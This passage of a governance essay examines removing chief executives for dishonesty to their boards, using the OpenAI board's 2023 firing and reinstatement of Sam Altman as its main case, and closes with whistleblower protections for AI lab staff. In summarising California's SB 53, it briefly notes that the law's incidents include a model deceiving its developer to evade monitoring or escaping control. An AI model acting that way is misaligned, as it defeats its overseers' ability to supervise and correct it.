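The argument for removal is that a board has to take much of what its chief executive says on trust. In the earlier example of 40 assurances, four of them false, a major decision that depends on any five has a 43% chance of resting on at least one falsehood. Each falsehood may be trivial, but the directors don't know where the next one will be. No board has time to check everything, so the directors need a chief executive whose statements they don't have to check. Waiting for one large lie before acting would also let a chief executive stay in the job by keeping each deception small.

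Some case law supports judging incidents together. In *Mbubaegbu v. Homerton University Hospital* (2018), Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that an employer could dismiss a surgeon for a series of lapses, even if no single lapse amounted to gross misconduct.

The main argument against removing a leader for a pattern of small lapses in candor is that almost anyone would fail that test. Most people are sometimes less than candid, and a hostile director who reads five years of messages will find examples. A pattern is also harder to answer than a particular accusation, because the executive can refute some of the examples and still face the rest. Directors who dislike a chief executive's strategy could use small lapses as a pretext for removal.

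Evidence about repeat offenders does not establish whether a leader's small lapses predict large ones. Fortune (2015) described a study of 219 indiscretions by chief executives, about a third of which involved dishonesty. One of the researchers said that in many of the cases that badly hurt the company, the chief executive was a repeat offender. The earlier lapses may have been warning signs, but journalists and investigators also look much harder into the past of someone who has just caused a disaster, so they are more likely to find such lapses.

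The case for removal is stronger if the board can prove each deception, the deceptions concerned things the board or senior colleagues relied on, and the chief executive knew the truth each time. Ideally, the board has also given a written warning. If the chief executive misleads directors again after that, the warning has failed, and the chief executive can't claim to have thought that nobody minded. If the board hasn't given a warning, it should usually try one before removal, unless the lies disabled a safeguard, such as a legal or safety review.

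### What boards usually do

Boards do not always dismiss a chief executive they catch lying. Larcker and Tayan, in *Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, searched news coverage from 2000 to 2015 for chief executives whose conduct was questionable but not clearly illegal, and found 38 cases. In 34% of the cases, the chief executive was reported to have lied to the board or shareholders about a personal matter, such as a criminal record or a false degree. Of all 38 chief executives, 58% eventually lost their jobs. Only questionable use of company money almost always led to dismissal, and some of those accused of lying stayed.

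In 32% of cases the board did something short of dismissal, such as cutting a bonus or taking away the title of chairman. Two of the chief executives who lost their jobs later got them back. The sample is small and leaves out cases that boards handled quietly, which probably include many warnings.

Researchers have more data on false accounts, but their results differ widely:

| Study | People covered | Share who lost their jobs |
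|---|---|---|
| Karpoff and colleagues | 2,206 people whom US enforcement actions identified as responsible, 1978–2006 | 93% by the end of the enforcement period |
| Beneish and colleagues | 427 chief executives of companies that intentionally misreported | 43% |
| Amiram and colleagues | Senior executives in severe misreporting cases, 2003–2015 | 39% fired when the misconduct came to light |

The 93% figure from *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers outcomes for people whom the authorities had already tied to the misconduct, over proceedings that can last years, so it shows what tends to happen after regulators build a case. A board deciding what to do in the first weeks is in a situation closer to the one examined in *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (Beneish, Marshall and Yang, 2016), in which most chief executives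 stayed.

Beneish and colleagues also found that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who had performed poorly before the misreporting, or who had an obvious successor already on the board, and more likely to keep a founder. Boards were about 15% more likely to keep one when outside directors had sold unusual amounts of stock alongside the chief executive while the accounts were wrong. Those directors may have trusted the chief executive more, or had their own reasons to avoid a fight. Either way, the outcome depended on more than the evidence of misconduct, which is a good reason to give the decision to directors who did not profit from the same events.

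Ethical lapses accounted for about one in eight forced chief executive departures at the world's 2,500 largest companies in 2007–11 and one in four in 2012–16, according to PwC's *Are CEOs Less Ethical Than in the Past*. Dismissals for ethical lapses rose from 3.9% to 5.3% of all departures, while other forced departures fell from 27.2% to 15.0%. Boards may have become stricter, or misconduct may have become easier to discover.

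### Severance, clawback and the incentive to tell the truth

Pay affects whether an executive tells the truth. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) estimated what executives gained from misreporting, including bonuses and profits on their shares, and what they lost, net of severance, when it was discovered. On average, executives gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million. But 25.9% came out ahead despite being caught, and only 7% of that group lost their jobs around the time of discovery. The estimates involve many judgment calls and leave out executives under criminal investigation, who probably lost the most.

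Guaranteed severance makes executives less afraid to bring the board bad news, and makes it easier for the board to end a bad relationship quickly. But a board that wants a quick exit may pay severance without finding out whether it has grounds to refuse, as McDonald's did with Easterbrook. An executive can then profit from a lie that the board doesn't discover before the exit agreement is signed. The board can reduce this risk by having the executive confirm in writing that specific disclosures are complete, paying the severance in installments, and reserving the right to stop payments if the confirmation proves false.

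Since late 2023, clawback rules have required companies listed in the US to recover excess bonuses from executives after correcting their accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A lie about a relationship or a legal review usually doesn't change the accounts, so a company needs a broader clawback clause of its own to recover bonuses in those cases.

BP used a clause of this kind. The board decided that Looney should keep no bonus or share awards for his work after he gave knowingly false assurances in July 2022. It took back half of his cash bonus for 2022 and six months' worth of a three-year share award, about £950,000 after tax. This was 3% of the total he lost. His dismissal accounted for another 10%, and he had automatically forfeited the remaining 87% when he resigned.

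So most of the money depended on Looney keeping his job, and comparatively little on whether he had told the truth. This is common when companies pay executives in shares they receive years later. The company has something to withhold from a dishonest executive, but executives also have a strong financial reason to hide anything that could end their employment.

Heavier penalties alone may make executives less willing to admit that they misled the board. Suppose an executive has given the board a false assurance and would lose $20 million if the directors found out. If the chance of discovery is 25%, staying silent costs $5 million on average, while confessing costs the full $20 million if the board treats a confession like a discovery. A purely self-interested executive would stay silent. If the contract limited the loss to $3 million for anyone who corrected a false statement within 30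 days, confessing in that time would cost less than the $5 million average loss from silence.

Such a clause would need limits, or executives could lie freely and confess only when exposure seemed likely. It should apply only once, and only if the executive confesses before anyone else has raised the matter. The board should still be able to remove the executive if the lie was serious enough, because the clause is meant to get the truth to the directors while they can still use it.

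## Announcing a removal and making it hold

A board can remove a chief executive with a vote, but it then needs employees, investors and business partners to accept the decision. BP had little trouble because Looney had resigned and admitted that he had not been fully transparent. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, without any such admission, and four days later they agreed to take him back. A board can do much of the preparation they lacked as routine work, before it has doubts about anyone.

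### What has to be ready

Above all, the board needs a successor who has agreed to serve, knows the reasons for the removal and will defend them to colleagues. The National Academy of Human Resources' *Best Practices in Emergency CEO Succession Planning* recommends naming emergency candidates, updating the list every year, and drafting statements for staff, the press and shareholders in advance. Its scenarios include dismissal. If directors review the list every year, they can ask a candidate about taking over without revealing a plan to remove the current leader.

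An executive who supplied evidence against the chief executive is a risky choice of successor, even on an interim basis. The new chief may have to admit to being the source when defending the removal, and colleagues may suspect that the person wanted the job. An independent director or an executive who had no part in the complaint avoids both problems.

Directors also have to agree on their reasons for the removal. In *Nine Mistakes To Avoid When Transitioning CEOs*, the lawyers Yaffe and Posey (2023) write that board members often don't readily agree on whether a departure is voluntary or for cause, so they leave it ambiguous. They advise boards to settle the question and record the answer in the minutes, because a board with no documented basis for its decision invites criticism and lawsuits. A quick test is to have each director separately write down the reason in two sentences. If their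 reasons differ, the board is not ready to answer questions from staff.

Briefing people early prepares them but risks a leak. If each person the board tells has a 5% chance of leaking the news, the chance of at least one leak is 26% with six people and 64% with 20. It therefore makes sense to tell only the few people whose support matters most, such as the finance chief, the heads of the largest teams and the biggest investor, but to give them a day or two's notice rather than a few minutes'. An SEC rule generally forbids listed companies from giving selected investors important unpublished information unless those investors agree to keep it confidential.

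The board must also take control of accounts and systems. Kelly and Rubin (2015), in *A Board Member’s “Go Bag” for the Unexpected CEO Termination*, advise directors to cut off the executive's computer and phone access promptly after the meeting, withdraw signing authority over bank accounts and cancel company credit cards. They add that the executive may hold posts in subsidiaries, that a dismissal can breach a loan agreement, and that directors can't simply remove a fellow director. A dismissed chief executive who refuses to leave the board may keep attending meetings until the shareholders vote. The board should also set written limits on the interim chief executive, including a ban on rehiring the predecessor without the board's consent.

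A plan for staff starts by listing the people whose departure would do the most damage and what might keep each of them. Some may have wanted the top job. Yaffe and Posey point out that a chief executive's removal can trigger "good reason" clauses, which let other executives leave with severance. Directors should be available to answer employees' questions on the day of the announcement, since staff will otherwise ask the person who has just left.

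Kelly and Rubin prefer a negotiated exit. They suggest giving the chief executive a complete offer, including a draft press release, and 48 to 72 hours to consider it, over a weekend if possible. This works for someone likely to leave quietly. But a chief executive whom directors suspect of playing colleagues off against one another could use that time to organize resistance, so the board would need to suspend the executive and restrict contact with staff while the offer is open.

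### What an announcement can say

Lawyers tend to favor vague announcements because a dismissed executive can sue for defamation. In July 2018 the bookseller Barnes & Noble announced that it had fired its chief executive, Demos Parneros, "for violations of the Company's policies", without saying which. He sued. Barnes & Noble (2019) argued in a letter to the court that New York law required him to prove, among other things, that the company was at fault for publishing a false and defamatory statement of fact. The judge dismissed his defamation claim because the press release was "substantially true", Publishers Weekly reported. But she let him pursue a claim that the timing of his firing was arbitrary, and the two sides settled confidentially in October 2020, according to Locus' *Barnes & Noble Legal News* (2020).

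Vague wording protected Barnes & Noble from the defamation claim, but it gave employees no means of judging the decision. A more specific statement need not be more dangerous if a document supports it. These invented examples run from the vaguest to the most precise:

| Wording | What staff learn | What the board may have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "The board has decided that the company needs new leadership." | Nothing about the reason | That it made this decision |
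| "The board no longer has confidence in the chief executive." | The directors have lost trust, but not over what | That the directors held this view |
| "The chief executive was repeatedly dishonest with the board." | The kind of failing | Several deliberate falsehoods |
| "On March 4 the chief executive told the board that the lawyers had cleared the launch. They had not." | One incident that they can weigh | The statement, and what the lawyers had decided |

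The last version gives staff much more information than the third but requires less proof, because it includes no claim about what the chief executive knew. In the US, a well-known executive who sued for defamation would also have to show that the board knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

Legal privilege is a smaller obstacle to explaining a removal than directors may think. Publishing a law firm's conclusions can put the privilege at risk, but quoting board minutes or an ordinary business email usually doesn't.

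Promises to witnesses can be harder to work around. An employee may have spoken on the condition that the chief executive never finds out, and even an account that omits the employee's name can identify them if they were the only other person in the room. Before the vote, the board should ask each witness what it may use, and look for at least one serious incident that it can prove without them. It should also ask what each witness will do if the chief executive leaves, because someone who complains about a boss may want the boss to change rather than leave.

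Listed companies must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, according to Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*. The four days begin when the company notifies the executive, even if the job ends later, according to SEC guidance reproduced by PwC. The company must disclose basic facts such as the name and date but need not say why it fired an officer, and Audit Analytics found that the amount companies disclose varies greatly. Yaffe and Posey say the SEC nevertheless expects companies to make clear whether a departure was voluntary and whether it was for cause. Anything a company says must not mislead investors, and the SEC objected that Easterbrook's account of his exit from McDonald's was misleading.

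Every audience should hear the same reasons, because a board that removes someone for telling people different things can't afford to do the same.

### From the vote to Altman's return

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday, November 16, 2023, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Murati that night. She had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo to the directors, so they were relying on her both as a source and as Altman's replacement.

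Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. It learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, when Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Scott wrote that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck", according to court documents described by GeekWire.

At noon on Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) immediately announced online that a board review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in their work. It gave no example. It predicted a "seamless transition" and said that Greg Brockman, whom the directors had just removed as chairman, would remain at the company. Brockman learned of this in a separate call and quit the same day. The directors had apparently announced that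 he would stay without knowing whether he agreed to. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and several other researchers also resigned by that night.

*OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that OpenAI declined to answer questions about what Altman had not been candid about. Others offered explanations. On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance. On Sunday morning, Scott emailed colleagues that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss", according to *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026).

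Microsoft prepared for Altman's supporters to leave OpenAI. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and unvested shares.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. Drew reported that the deal might have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled a call that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly. Sutskever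 did not know what the obstacles were, but Microsoft may have been one, since a 2019 OpenAI memo gave it a say over any merger.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. The mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, so a director could reasonably believe that in some circumstances the company should not survive. Sutskever could imagine such circumstances too, but did not think they existed that weekend. Toner's reply was a disastrous message to employees worried about their jobs, and they later quoted it back to the board.

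On Sunday Altman was in OpenAI's offices, wearing a visitor's badge. By then Murati was trying to reverse the decision she had been chosen to carry out, and had told the board she was rehiring him. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages between that evening and the next morning. When he asked for news about the directors, she answered, "Sam this is very bad." She told him the directors had explained all their reasons to her and remained convinced, and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

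The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch. They also said in a second statement, again without giving an example, that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Shear soon wrote publicly that the board had handled the removal and the communications about it very badly. Late that night, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

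On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They complained that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. Murati's name came first on the letter. More than 700 of about 770 employees (over 90%) signed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). OpenAI later put the share at over 95%. Sutskever also signed, and wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Fortune (2023) reported.

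After Sutskever switched sides, three directors were left to negotiate. On Tuesday Altman discussed possible new directors with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, according to an unredacted copy of their messages described by GeekWire. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussions.

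Late that evening, OpenAI announced an agreement, and Altman and Taylor gave staff the details on November 29:

- Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director.
- Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo.
- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.
- Microsoft received a nonvoting observer, who could attend board meetings and see confidential information.
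- The new board would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

The old directors gave up most of their power but secured some protections. D'Angelo stayed, Altman lost his board seat until the following March, and an investigation would follow. But Altman had helped choose the people who would run it. In the messages to Microsoft, he proposed the three-person board and said Taylor would handle the inquiry. Summers was not an obvious ally, since Smith called him "too risky" and Altman accepted him reluctantly. Even so, a chief executive should not help select the people who will judge his conduct, and the directors no longer had the leverage to insist on that.

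### Why the decision did not hold

The lack of stated reasons hurt the board. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and he called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". The directors had written evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo, but Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati.

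The directors had at least one incident that did not depend on Murati. Toner had reportedly found that Altman claimed safety approval for three additions to GPT-4 when only one had it. Two sentences about this would have given staff something concrete to weigh, although Altman could have answered that he had made an honest mistake. Better reasons might still not have been enough, since Murati had heard the directors' reasons in full by Sunday and still wanted Altman back.

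Sutskever has since blamed the process, which he called "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Toner defended the secrecy in a 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known of the plan. Her fear may have been a good reason to keep the plan from Altman, but it is a weaker reason for giving Murati less than a day's notice, since she already knew of the complaints against him and the whole plan depended on her. More time would have helped only if the directors had used it to find out how staff would react, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

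Many of them did feel strongly. Brockman, Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, which is good evidence that some senior staff were loyal to Altman. That weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers cited the letter as evidence of support for Altman.

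But the number of signatures overstates how many people trusted Altman. Sutskever, who had accused him of a pattern of lying, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also signed. According to a news report republished by SarkariForms, she told the jury she believed at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. She feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

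Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion comes to more than $30 million per employee, though some held far more than others. That gave engineers a reason to sign regardless of what they thought of Altman's honesty. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares, and Campbell gave a different motive, but people rarely admit to acting for money. Nobody appears to have surveyed the signatories, so the effect of money is impossible to separate from that of loyalty.

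Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, and its leverage came mainly from its offer to hire OpenAI's employees. With the offer, hundreds of employees who wanted to leave could threaten to move together and keep working on the same projects. Otherwise, each would have had to find a new employer, and many would probably have waited. Nadella testified that he would have preferred not to hire them, but that their going to competitors would have been worse.

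Fear that the company would collapse seems to be the best single explanation for the reversal, because it accounts for people who distrusted Altman and still signed. Murati gave the same reason at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. But Toner said in the podcast interview that people at the company heard only two options, Altman's immediate return or OpenAI's destruction, when others existed. Her claim was never tested. The early resignations and Microsoft's offer made a collapse look likely, and the board's silence gave staff little reason to risk one.

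The directors' most avoidable failure was choosing an interim chief executive who would not defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. In testimony that Field quotes, Toner said Murati was watching for the wind's direction and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati did not seem to understand that she had a pivotal part in legitimizing the dismissal herself.

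Murati, however, testified that her concerns had been "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. If so, she could complain about him and still want him back without contradicting herself. The directors seem to have assumed that because she agreed with much of their criticism, she would also agree with removing him. If they had asked her a week earlier, they could have found someone else, or learned that they had nobody and waited.

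### What the 2026 trial settled

The events of that weekend came up again in the spring of 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves and breaking a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. His lawyer, Steven Molo, made Altman's honesty central to the case. While questioning Altman, Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said Altman misled or lied to others. In his closing argument, he told jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

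Murati testified that she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman rejected such testimony and called himself "honest and trustworthy". He said he did not believe he had misled people in business and that he generally stepped aside from decisions where he might have a conflict of interest.

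Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Taylor said Altman had been forthright with the new board about his conflicts. Both worked with Altman at OpenAI, while some of the witnesses against him had left after disputes or founded competitors, so neither group was disinterested. Achiam's evidence does not rebut Murati's, because Altman could have been honest with him and not with her.

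The court documents narrowed the older dispute over whether the board knew of ChatGPT's release in advance. In a filing described by GeekWire, Altman said the board had talked for months about building a chat product, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about that release.

On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

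The verdict therefore neither cleared Altman of misleading his board nor found that he had done so. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the question, because the jury would have decided what OpenAI's leaders had promised Musk, not whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman in 2023. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and an appeal would mainly concern when Musk should have sued.

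## How staff at AI developers can report doubts about their leaders

Doubts about Altman reached OpenAI's directors in 2023 through Sutskever, a fellow director, and Murati, a senior executive. Most employees don't have that kind of access to a board. Suppose a safety researcher runs part of the review her company requires before it releases a model. Before the review is finished, a colleague shows her the slides from the last board meeting, where the chief executive told the directors that the model had passed.

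She works in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Since January 1, 2026, her main protection there has been the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started training, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

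An employee may not know whether her company qualifies as a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff published that month by the evaluation group METR, also named Google and Anthropic among the developers that California or European rules govern.

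### Which employees and concerns SB 53 covers

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the team that handles catastrophic risk. The researcher almost certainly qualifies. A colleague in investor relations who saw the same slides probably does not, and neither does a contractor who tests models.

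A covered employee may report two kinds of concern. One is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage.

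The other kind of concern is a breach of SB 53's own safety rules, and this suits the researcher better. An unfinished review does not show that the model could kill dozens of people, but it may break one of two rules:

- A large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. If the framework requires the review before release, and the company releases the model without it, the company has broken the law whatever the chief executive believed.
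- A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large one must not mislead about its compliance with its framework either. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

It is unclear whether the second rule covers a lie told only to the board. The wording is not limited to public statements, but it restricts what the developer says, and a company could argue that it makes no statement when its chief executive briefs its own directors. An earlier version of the bill was more direct. It protected employees who disclosed misstatements about the management of critical risks, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The researcher has a stronger case if the company repeats the claim publicly, for example in the report it must publish with each new model. Until then, her complaint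 should put the missing review before the slides.

SB 53 does not cover a lie to the board about an ordinary business matter, such as whether the largest customer has renewed its contract. An employee who reports such a lie would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a statute, rule or regulation. Lying to directors is often a breach of fiduciary duty, but that duty comes largely from court decisions rather than statutes. The lie could also be securities fraud if the company used it to sell shares. The California attorney general's hotline accepts reports about breaches of fiduciary responsibility, but it is doubtful that the law would protect an employee who was fired for reporting the lie about the renewal there.

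### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these concerns anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

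For doubts about a chief executive, the quarterly report is the most useful part of the law, because it means independent directors should eventually see the complaint. But a complaint that arrives just after one report may wait three months for the next, and the average wait would be about six weeks. The company could easily release the model in that time.

The exclusion of an accused officer is also limited. SB 53 does not specify who opens or investigates a complaint, and it does not stop colleagues from telling an accused chief executive about it. The general counsel and the finance chief, who usually answer to the chief executive, are officers too and still receive the report. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law does not define a "reasonable" process, so a company might put the channel under its own lawyers or even under an executive whom employees could want to report.

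The exclusion also depends on what the employee writes. If the researcher tactfully reports that "the board may have received inaccurate information about the review", she has arguably not accused anyone, so the company could send her complaint to the chief executive. She should name the chief executive and quote the slide, while leaving open the possibility of an honest mistake.

The company may be able to identify her if only a few people knew that the review was unfinished, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid it to try. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an employee who met only the good-faith standard, and whose identity came out, would have no claim under this part of the law.

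If the company fires the researcher and she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order the company to pay her legal fees and can grant a temporary remedy while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant that remedy. State fines are a weaker deterrent, since the penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a breach of the safety rules.

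### Whom the researcher can tell

| Recipient | Who else may see the report | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | More senior managers, possibly the chief executive | SB 53 |
| The anonymous channel | The staff who run it, then officers and directors other than the accused | SB 53, if she has reasonable cause |
| An independent director | The rest of the board, which usually includes the chief executive | Probably SB 53, though it does not name directors |
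| The attorney general or a federal authority | Other agencies, the governor or lawmakers, but not through a public records request | SB 53 |
| An outside safety evaluator | The evaluator's staff, and the company if the evaluator asks about it | None in SB 53 |
| A journalist | Potentially everyone | None in SB 53 |

The attorney general can enforce the safety rules but has no duty to tell the directors that someone misled them. An independent director can correct the board's false belief in an afternoon by asking for the signed review. If the release is weeks away, the employee's best plan is probably to file a report through the channel and ask that it go straight to the chair of the board's audit or safety committee. If the release is days away, she may need to contact the attorney general at the same time.

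An employee should speak to her own lawyer before reporting doubts about a leader, because even internal reports carry some risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an assessment by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower program. The whistleblower had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases in 2021, and in 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures cover different groups of people, so they don't establish how much more often internal reporters face retaliation. Reporting internally plausibly does raise the risk, because a company is unlikely to punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

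Going public is the least protected choice but can have the most effect. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Three senators with very different views on AI then backed the same bill. But Coxon had given up the job first and was warning about AI in general. Accusing a named chief executive would also risk a defamation suit.

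### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York's law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Staff there can already use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers contractors and former employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 has no 50-victim threshold, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. An employee must normally try to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless she reasonably believes that telling the employer would lead someone to destroy evidence.

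Illinois has a frontier AI law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. The state's general Whistleblower Act is the clearest of the state laws on whether a researcher can safely go to a director. Since 2025 it has expressly protected employees who tell a board member about something they believe in good faith to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Like California's law, it offers little protection to someone whose only complaint is that the chief executive misled the board about a customer.

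In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects a much wider group of people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, protection for reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act starts in August 2026. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. A false statement to the board is not in itself a breach of the AI Act, so a European colleague of the researcher would also do better to report the missing review.

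No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would protect staff who report AI-related violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public, even if they report only inside the company, but Congress has not passed it. Federal agencies also seem less eager to act on reports than they were. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes reduced enforcement by the SEC and the Justice Department and lower whistleblower awards, although it says regulators still prioritize conduct involving AI.

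### Where a complaint about the chief executive goes

The companies' own policies matter most in the first few days, before any court or agency is involved. The table shows what five developers had published by January 2026.

| Company | Published reporting policy | Where a complaint about the chief executive goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The compliance team, which may notify a board committee |
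| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with no separate route that AIWI describes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Unpublished |
| Meta | No | Unpublished |
| xAI | No | Unpublished |

The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on January 12 divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. The compliance team checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns a credible misconduct report to investigators, who collect documents and interview people. The team "may" notify the audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. For a safety concern, compliance staff and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation. If the researcher worked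 there and described her complaint as a gap in the launch process, OpenAI might never investigate what the chief executive told the board, so she should report it as misconduct too.

OpenAI's investigators take their findings to "the appropriate manager", who agrees on the outcome and any discipline. A chief executive's only manager is the board, and the policy does not say that findings about the chief executive go to the board. A conscientious compliance team would presumably see the conflict and call a director, but an employee has to trust that it will. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the lack of a separate process for complaints about senior leaders as one of the remaining gaps. It also calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published, and finds that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

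OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. The confidentiality section of the 2026 version has no such ban, and says instead that the company cannot access the data that would reveal who sent an anonymous report. That helps against a technical search, but not against one like Staley's attempt to find the letter writer at Barclays, which relied on postage records and detective work.

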